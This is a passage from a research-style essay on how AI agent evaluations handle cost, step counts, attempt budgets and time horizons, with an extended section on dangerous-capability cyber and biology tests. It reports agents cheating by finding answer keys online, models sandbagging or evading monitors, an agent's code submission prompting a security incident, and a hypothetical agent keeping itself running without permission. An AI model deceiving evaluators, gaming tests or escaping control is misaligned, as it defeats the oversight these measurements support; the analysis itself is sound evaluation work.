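Each agent has its own step limit. An agent whose failures take 50 steps on average scores zero if its limit is 50, but keeps half its score if its limit is 100. The paper's main finding, that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary, comes from dividing the success rate by the efficiency score, so it includes this penalty. *UI-CUBE* (2025) reports step counts separately, which is clearer, and found that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks. Both sets of agents are now dated. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that above-human success rates have been reported for several newer models on a version of the OSWorld tasks.

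The case for counting cost is stronger when cost is measured in money. *AI Agents That Matter* compared three elaborate programming agents, which debugged or reflected on their own code, with simple baselines on 164 problems. One baseline retried a model up to five times when its program failed the example tests, gradually making the model's output more random. No elaborate agent was significantly more accurate than this baseline, and one cost over 50 times as much. Plotting accuracy against cost with the baselines included showed that simple retrying could match gains that researchers had credited to planning and reflection.

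The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* extended such plots to nine benchmarks and 21,730 runs. Some agents guessed answers from common patterns, and in eight cases an agent found the answer key online. The researchers discovered both behaviors by reading logs with the help of a language model. A cost penalty would probably have rewarded the cheating, since looking up an answer usually costs less than working it out.

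### Do rankings change when cost counts?

More expensive agents often score higher, but many of the gains are too small to trust. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. For each one, they listed the agents that no cheaper agent could match, in order of cost, and tested whether each step up in price brought a real improvement. For 27 of the 35 steps, the data were insufficient to establish one. On one software benchmark, the leader cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a rival that cost $34.16, but with only 48 tasks the difference was not statistically significant. Even in the best case, where one agent solves every task the other does, it must solve six more tasks (12.5 points) to reach the usual threshold for significance.

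The dollar figures are also unreliable. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the logs and found that a published figure could be up to 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software counted some tokens twice.

Even with accurate figures, the winner depends on what a success is worth. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying cost by a stated weight and subtracting the result from the success rate. With the CWE-bench figures, a buyer who pays for one attempt per repository should choose Claude Opus 5.5 over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only if a working repair is worth more than about $19. For a buyer who pays for four attempts and can recognize a working patch, the threshold rises to about $129 because retries close much of the gap, so no single discount for cost would suit both buyers.

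### One number or a whole curve

A discounted score helps people choose between agents and gives developers a target for tuning them. Fixing the formula in advance also prevents developers from advertising whichever budget favours their own product. But a small change in the formula can change which system wins. In *The Cost of Knowing* (2026), a system that took the best of four answers beat one that used less computation by 0.9169 to 0.9103 on accuracy, but lost by 0.5169 to 0.5217 once the score penalised computation. A slightly smaller penalty would have reversed the second result.

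A budget curve, which navigation researchers proposed in 2018 for exploration, shows where such reversals happen. On all three benchmarks in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the best model changed with the token limit, though one of the reversals was not statistically significant. In *SceneActBench* (2026), the order of agents changed as the limit rose from 10 steps to 150. A curve also serves people with different needs, such as an attacker who can easily retry and a bank that can't tolerate one mistake. Plotting a curve over attempts takes little extra work, because the estimator gives every value of pass@k up to n from the same n runs.

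*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses the average height of the curve up to a maximum budget as a compromise, but someone still has to choose that maximum. Averaged over budgets of one to ten attempts, agent A scores 0.10 and agent B scores 0.41. Over budgets of one to 100 attempts, A still scores 0.10, but B scores 0.91.

It is better to publish the curve than a discounted score, because a reader can calculate the score from the curve but not the reverse. The curve should come from runs in which the agent knows its budget, as in the search for chairs. Extra time can lower a score. In an astronomy task described in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimated how far light from distant objects had shifted towards red. With little information about the task, agents with a long time budget scored worse than those with a short one (−0.71 against −0.43, where 1 is perfect), apparently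 because they pursued a wrong approach further. When the researchers told them more about how the task worked, the longer budget helped.

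## What an efficiency discount would hide in dangerous-capability tests

Dangerous-capability tests assess whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low can leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They give it good tools, long runs and repeated attempts, and often test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

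The thresholds in these tests describe what someone could achieve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model can reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Neither threshold depends on how many steps the model takes.

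In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried an early alternative to pass-or-fail grading. They estimated how much expert help an agent needed to finish a task it could not finish alone. At each step, an expert could pick the best of several actions the model proposed. Picking one of N options supplies at most log₂ N bits, so choosing among eight options at each of five steps supplies at most 15 bits. An agent that needs 15 bits of help is further from acting alone than one that needs three, however long their runs are.

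### One success in fifty attempts

Suppose an agent breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $50. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or 13%, so someone who pays for up to 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. That costs $5,000 at most, and about $2,200 on average if they stop at the first success.

A squared efficiency score would make this agent look harmless. Suppose an expert needs 100 actions and the agent takes 200 on every attempt. Each success scores (100/200)², or 25%, and each failure scores zero, so the average is 0.5%. If the evaluator instead counts all actions through the first success, a typical run ends on the 35th attempt, after 7,000 actions, and scores 0.02%.

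Agents that pose different risks can also get the same score. Here is the earlier agent beside one that matches the expert's action count but succeeds less often. The cost of an attempt is proportional to the number of actions.

| | Agent with 200 actions | Agent with 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cost per attempt | $50 | $25 |
| Squared efficiency score | 0.5% | 0.5% |
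| Efficiency score without squaring | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average cost of a success | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Chance of a success for $5,000 | 87% | 63% |

The unsquared score ranks the agents correctly. It divides the success rate by the number of actions, so it is inversely proportional to the average cost of a success, as long as cost is proportional to the number of actions and failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Squaring breaks that relationship. But even from the unsquared score of 1%, a safety evaluator can't tell that $5,000 will probably buy a working attack, which is what they need to know.

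Sums like these are realistic. In a 2026 exercise on its own research platform, AISI found that one model could discover a five-step route to other users' data using less than £150 of tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If the agent always succeeds on 2% of networks and never on the rest, retrying doesn't help an attacker with a particular target. But an attacker who would settle for any of 100 randomly chosen networks would still have an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Anthropic reports a similar success rate for Mythos 5.1. In a search for flaws at about 830 entry points into open-source programs, it reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, on 17 of them, or about 2%. Successes this rare would barely change an average score.

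The figure also holds only if the attacker can recognize a success. This is easy when a program either runs the attacker's code or doesn't, but much harder with a laboratory protocol, which may look right and still fail.

The last assumption, that a failure costs nothing beyond the $50, is often the least realistic.

### How evaluators count attempts and budgets

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an attack takes a series of linked steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Across the seven models it compares, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill for this. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI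 cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. Anthropic counts the successful runs among five attempts in each of two conditions. It also reports partial progress pooled over three attempts, so the two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's card also includes SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out how programs function without seeing their source code. For that test, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's first-attempt success rate.

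| Test | Attempts | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, company network | 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times, GPT-5.5 3 times |
| AISI, industrial control system | 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | 5 per flaw | Several reasoning settings | GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest setting |
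| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 4 per program | Tokens added up over all four | Astra solved 99.2%, up from 88.0% with one attempt |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 10 per flaw | 300 turns per attempt | Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 runs |

None of these results gives less credit for a late or inefficient success. Where the developers measure efficiency, they report it separately. OpenAI notes that Astra used about a quarter as many tokens on SRE-Bench as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7% within four attempts. This is a useful way to show that the same work now takes fewer tokens without discounting the success rate.

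Whether evaluators use the average or the best result also matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. Safety evaluators need the average to judge how dependable the model is, and the count of nine to judge what a patient attacker could achieve. The count should weigh more if an attacker loses little by failing.

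For its hardest tests, OpenAI replaced attempt counts with long runs. It asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working on parts of the problem. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas, so Astra received none of the help that Phuong and colleagues measured in bits. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. The model adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. A score based on steps would have reduced the credit for those 41 hours of work, although the delay would hardly deter a criminal.

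Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assesses how far a model could reduce the cost of a serious cyberattack, using experts' estimates of what each step costs. If one step normally takes $20,000 of skilled labour, the agent in the worked example completes it for an eighth of that, $2,500 on average, despite its squared score of 0.5%. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyber risk under Google's framework but not the critical level.

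The right budget depends on who might attack. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends stating what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attackers are, from novices to organized groups. For example, $5,000 is a small budget for a criminal gang but may be more than a teenager can afford.

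### Are these budgets large enough?

Ten attempts can roughly measure a success rate of 30% or 60%, but they can't rule out one of 2%. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all ten attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. An evaluator needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the 2% agent succeed at least once.

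That many attempts would be expensive but possible. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, 149 attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $116,000. AISI has also released a tool that adds runs where an estimate is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable. Such tools require care when successes are rare, because a string of failures can look like a stable estimate of zero.

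More attempts can't always replace longer ones. Extra short attempts add nothing on a task that takes a long run, and the company network seems to be such a task. No model in AISI's tests completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Where short attempts can succeed, though, many of them may be better than one long run. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. If short attempts were independent, spending the 50 million tokens on 25 of them would give a 72% chance of at least one success. An evaluator should therefore vary both the number of attempts and their length.

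METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, sensibly argues that the raw score at a reasonable budget is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending when extra spending brings large gains. Extra spending does bring large gains on AISI's ranges, but accounting for it doesn't require a discount. The Decoder reports that AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets to find the point where more computing stops extending what they can do.

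Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Like an efficiency score, it combines success and spending in one number, but it is in dollars, so a reader can compare it with what an attacker might pay. It also helps evaluators choose a budget. AISI found that as the token limit on each attempt rises, cost per success first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake.

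Stopping a safety test at the cheapest point on that curve could miss dangerous capabilities, though, because the hardest tasks may be solvable only at budgets where the average success costs more. An attacker might be willing to pay the difference. Cost per success is also undefined when there are no successes. After ten failures at $50 each, the evaluator knows only that the cost per success is probably more than about $190.

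### When failure is expensive

Failed attempts can have consequences for real attackers. A defender may notice them, or a service may lock an account. An experiment may use up material that is hard to replace, and some mistakes can't be undone. In these settings, an agent that succeeds in few attempts is more dangerous than one that needs many, and a test that allows retries without penalty overstates the threat from the less efficient agent.

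The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the whole campaign. With no limit on attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is:

p / (p + d(1 − p))

For the agent that succeeds 2% of the time, even a small risk makes a large difference within 100 attempts.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
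|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 100% | 2% |

Most current cyber tests correspond to the first row. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and concludes that the model may therefore be unable to attack well-defended systems. AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

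In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders and 0% to 55% of the time against AI defenders. On one set of networks, the best defence stopped every attack for as little as $1.31 per session. The study identifies monitoring as the critical factor, which supports the view that being noticed matters a great deal. But the lower success rates don't show how much of the defenders' success came from catching failed attempts, since a good defender also stops attacks that would otherwise have worked.

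Irregular provides some evidence that a model can become much better at attacking without becoming any harder to catch. On Irregular's shorter tasks, Astra averaged 100% both in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that tested evasion, the two models were almost level, at 52% and 51%. This is only one comparison on a small set of tasks.

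So efficiency is sometimes part of the danger, but that doesn't justify a fixed discount, because the right penalty depends on how closely someone is watching. Suppose two agents would both complete an attack if nobody interrupted them, one in 50 visible actions and the other in 200. The table gives their chances of finishing if each action carries a small risk of being stopped.

| Risk per action | 50 actions | 200 actions | Ratio |
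|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.004% | about 2,200 |

A squared score would always rate the first agent 16 times better. That penalizes the slower agent far too much if hardly anyone is watching and far too little if defenders are alert. A better approach is to build the defender, the locked account or the limited supplies into the test and report the plain success rate. Inefficient agents will then fail as often as they would in reality, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess at a formula.

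If evaluators count actions, they should count the ones a defender could see. An agent can reason privately or practice on a copy of the target without setting off alarms. If this hidden search lets it attack the real target in few actions, the low count may be weak evidence of generalization, but the agent is still dangerous because it makes fewer visible mistakes.

AI companies can themselves attach consequences to failure. For biological risks, OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow people down. It expects that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help and so would keep running into these barriers. A model that gave the same help in fewer exchanges would weaken that protection, which is a good reason to measure how many exchanges a task takes. But bans don't affect someone who runs an openly released model on their own computer. AISI found that two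 recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Tests of these safeguards also have to count the attacker's attempts. For a budget of n attacks, OpenAI counts a model as robust only if it resists all n. A safeguard that stops 98% of attacks has only a 13% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attacks. Anthropic lets an automated attacker make 400 calls to a protected model, tells it when a call is blocked, and allows it to go back and try something else. The test never bans the attacker, so it probably overstates what someone could do with one account. Overstating this is the safer error, because a determined person can open more accounts.

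Failed attempts sometimes attract attention. In one of AISI's 2026 tests, an agent tried to get its code accepted by a real software project. Scientific American reports that AISI's monitoring detected unusual network traffic and the project's maintainer rejected the code. A test that counted only successes would have recorded nothing, though the failure was serious enough for AISI to declare a security incident.

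### Wasting steps on purpose

A model might deliberately do badly on a test to appear less dangerous, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. An efficiency discount would make sandbagging easier, because a model could lower its score by wasting steps, without failing any tasks.

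A model that can complete every task in as many actions as an expert could lower its squared efficiency score to 25% just by taking twice as many actions. It could recheck its work or explore a few dead ends, and an evaluator might well take this for caution. To lower its success rate to 25%, it would have to fail three-quarters of the tasks, and some of those failures would look odd next to its successes on harder tasks.

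The argument is right that a model can lower its discounted score by wasting steps, but this is a poor way to hide a dangerous ability. The model still completes every task, so its success rate is 100% and the evaluator has a full record of it doing the dangerous thing. Wasting steps hides the ability only if a decision is based on the discounted score alone. The argument is also based so far on arithmetic rather than observed cases.

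A tight budget creates the same weakness in an ordinary success rate. AISI limits runs to 2.5 million tokens when it compares models over time, and says that this understates what they can do. A model that needs 1 million tokens for a task could fail it by wasting another 1.5 million. With a limit of 50 million, it would have to waste 49 million, which would be much harder to disguise as careful work. Large budgets therefore offer some protection against sandbagging, as well as showing what a model can do when it isn't sandbagging.

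### Low scores and better harnesses

A better harness can also raise an efficiency score quickly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Attackers can build new harnesses after the safety tests are over.

Suppose a better harness raises the success rate of the agent in the first example from 2% to 8% and halves its actions to 100. Its squared score jumps from 0.5% to 8%, a sixteenfold increase, and the average cost of a success falls from $2,500 to about $310. The jump reflects a real change, but it comes late. Before the new harness, an attacker with $5,000 already had an 87% chance of success, yet a score of 0.5% would have given an evaluator little reason to worry.

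Harness changes vary widely in their effect, and some hardly matter. In one version of ExploitBench, Anthropic prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and its average rose only from 11.8 to 12.6 of 16 attack stages. AISI and Irregular used software that condensed a model's history during long runs, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the software rather than the models.

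Plain success rates can also jump. No model, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, had completed AISI's industrial range until the later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators therefore need to repeat their tests when a model or its harness changes, whichever score they use.

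## How autonomy evaluations treat time, budget and cost

Autonomy evaluations test how long and difficult a job an AI agent can finish without human help. Some of the jobs are AI research tasks, because a developer whose models can do AI research could build better models much sooner. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) connects such tests to the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system.

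An "eight-hour task" in these evaluations is one that takes a skilled person eight hours. The agent might finish it in 40 minutes, or it might use tokens that cost more than the person's wages. METR's best-known measure is based on how long tasks take people and is not adjusted for what the agent spends.

### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that an agent completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

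1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
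3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The fitted curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6.

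The formula doesn't count the agent's own steps. Two agents that solve the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one uses 20 commands per task and the other uses 2,000. Unlike the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3, human time here only determines how hard a task is. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, but this speed doesn't raise their horizon.

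A horizon therefore doesn't show whether an agent diagnosed a fault or tried fifty fixes until the tests passed. METR does exclude one kind of brute force through its choice of tasks. It would not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could easily divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

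### How precise are the latest estimates?

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours less than three months after Claude Opus 4.5 had set the record at about five. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks were more often guesses, and the model had solved most of the available tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

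In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse when success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

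The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, but it still depends on difficulty rising evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

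Real work may be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures for AI use inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary jobs and that scores drop substantially when people grade the work as a whole.

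### Spending until performance levels off

METR sets its token budgets high on purpose. Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that the headline horizons are meant to show the best a model can do regardless of cost, as he describes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far past that point, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. This makes sense for finding the limit of what a model can do, but the minimum cost of a result can't be worked out from METR's total spending.

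*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier METR project, showed how much the budget can matter. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in total.

| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as people |
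| 8 hours | People scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

The ranking flipped because the agents were fast but poor at building on what they had already found. They could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so two hours gave them many tries, while a person needed much of that time to understand the problem. With longer budgets, the agents could make more attempts and keep the best result, but people kept improving their solutions. An evaluator who tested only at two hours would have concluded that the agents were far better researchers, the opposite of the conclusion from testing only at 32 hours.

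Those results came from 2024 models. METR has since found a similar pattern with money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The agents had up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%.

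This was a hard test, because the agents started from a solution that volunteers had already improved 78 times, and the models tested are no longer the strongest. In a later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active time to speed up a training script with help from one of two models. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a good sign that models are improving quickly as research assistants, but the pilot doesn't measure the newer model's expenditure horizon when it works alone.

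### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the agent's *half-life*:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

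An agent with a two-hour half-life would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The half-life model is attractive because it needs only one number per agent, but it predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, while METR estimated 1 hour 10 minutes.

The choice of curve matters most for long tasks. The table extends both curves from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with β = 0.6 for the logistic curve.

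| Length of task for a person | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours, a working week | 10% | 33% |
| 160 hours, a working month | 0.01% | 17% |

An agent that can do a day and a half of work would have almost no chance of finishing a month-long project on the first curve, but would finish about one in six on the second. METR's tasks were too short to test either prediction.

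Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that gets through the first day of a project without failing would be fairly unlikely to fail on the second. Zhao replies that a horizon curve can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

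Averaging over easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall over time even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. On average, it completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If these figures are treated as a single agent's progress through a single task, its failure rate appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to about 6% an hour after the fourth. This happens because nearly all of the agent's successes at longer lengths come from the easier tasks, not because it becomes more reliable.

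Repeated runs of the same task help by showing how much tasks differ. But Zhao points out that evaluators must also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of requested steps made the models less accurate even on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt explained much of the effect. Final results on tasks of different lengths are therefore inconclusive about endurance, and the best test is to check an agent's progress at fixed points within long tasks.

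### What does an hour of an agent's work cost?

Ord also asked whether agents were getting longer horizons by spending more. He defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by that horizon, which is measured by how long the task takes a person. Using a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, he found the lowest hourly cost on each model's curve. These lowest costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

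Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes but $120 an hour at two hours. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would still fail half the time. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would lag further and further behind METR's trend. He also warned that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to be estimates and might be several times too high.

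The main reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, uses METR's records of individual runs. It finds that successful runs near a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and that this percentage shows no upward trend across models. On tasks of one to two hours, GPT-5's median successful run cost $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

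The two methods differ because a model's horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. Raising the budget from $10 to $20 may allow GPT-5 to finish more four-hour tasks, which shifts the whole curve and raises the horizon. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. The reply estimates that this division overstates hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

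The reply is more convincing about the cost of ordinary successes, and Ord's upward trend relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the models with doubtful prices. But the 3% figure makes agents look cheaper than they are, because they tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs noticeably raised the cost for several older reasoning models, though not for most others. Ord's wider point is also still partly right, since the last gains before a plateau can cost far more than the first ones.

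*Agent economics* joins Ord's two ideas in a rough model. If an agent fails at a constant rate, the cost of each success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows only in proportion to it. Let c be the agent's cost and w the person's wage, both per hour of human time. The agent then stops being cheaper at a length of:

t = h × log₂(w/c)

With a half-life of 12 hours, a wage of $120 and an agent that costs 3% of that, or $3.60, the limit is about 61 hours. Halving the agent's price adds only one half-life, raising the limit to 73 hours, so price cuts alone would hardly extend what agents can profitably do. This result depends entirely on the constant failure rate. With the logistic curve from the previous table, the limit is nearly 4,000 hours, and halving the price more than triples it. Both limits go far beyond the data, so neither is a forecast. Still,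 the argument that price cuts matter little is weak now that Ord himself doubts that the failure rate is constant.

Comparing hourly costs also assumes that a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task. A contributor to *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord* calls this implausible. If longer tasks are worth more per hour, customers may accept a higher hourly cost for them.

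### Retrying and working steadily

Agents like A and B, from the discussion of repeated attempts, can both have a 50% horizon of eight hours. A is steady and always completes the same half of the eight-hour tasks, while B is erratic and has a 50% chance of completing any of them on each attempt. The table gives their chances of completing four jobs, assuming that attempts are independent and that the agent can tell when it has failed.

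| Job | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| One task, up to three attempts | 50% | 88% |
| The same task five times in a row, no retries | 50% | 3% |
| Five different tasks in a row, no retries | 3% | 3% |
| Five different tasks in a row, up to three attempts each | 3% | 51% |

The erratic agent is more worrying when the work consists of varied problems with a clear test of success, as in much AI research, because it can try an experiment, see that the score hasn't improved and start again. The steady agent is more worrying when the work is repetitive and allows no mistakes. For example, an agent trying to keep itself running without permission might have to renew a rented server every week without attracting attention, and one failure could end the effort.

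Real agents are somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 can't do the tasks it always failed, retrying can't raise its success rate on these tasks overall above about two-thirds.

Zhao cites an analysis in which Merlet Echavarría found a similar pattern across models. The horizon at which four runs in a row succeed half the time is on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The gap would be much larger if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent. On the curve for Opus 4.6, for example, the four-run horizon would then be 16 times shorter, or 45 minutes. Much of an agent's horizon therefore comes from tasks it can do reliably, so agents are closer to the steady agent than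 a 50% success rate might suggest.

Retrying also helps less when the agent can't recognize a good result. METR already runs each task several times, so it could report three horizons for each model: one for a single run, one for at least one success in several runs, and one for success in all of them. Evaluators could then use the horizon that fits the threat that concerns them.

### One agent at two prices

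The case for including cost is stronger in autonomy evaluations than in tests of whether an attacker can succeed once. An agent that escaped human control and had to pay for its own computing would need to earn more than it spent. Cost also limits scale. With $1 million a day, someone could buy about 8,300 hours of human-equivalent work at $120 an hour, or about 278,000 hours at $3.60. A model that can do research only at $120 an hour is a much smaller threat than one that can do it at $3.60, even if both have the same time horizon.

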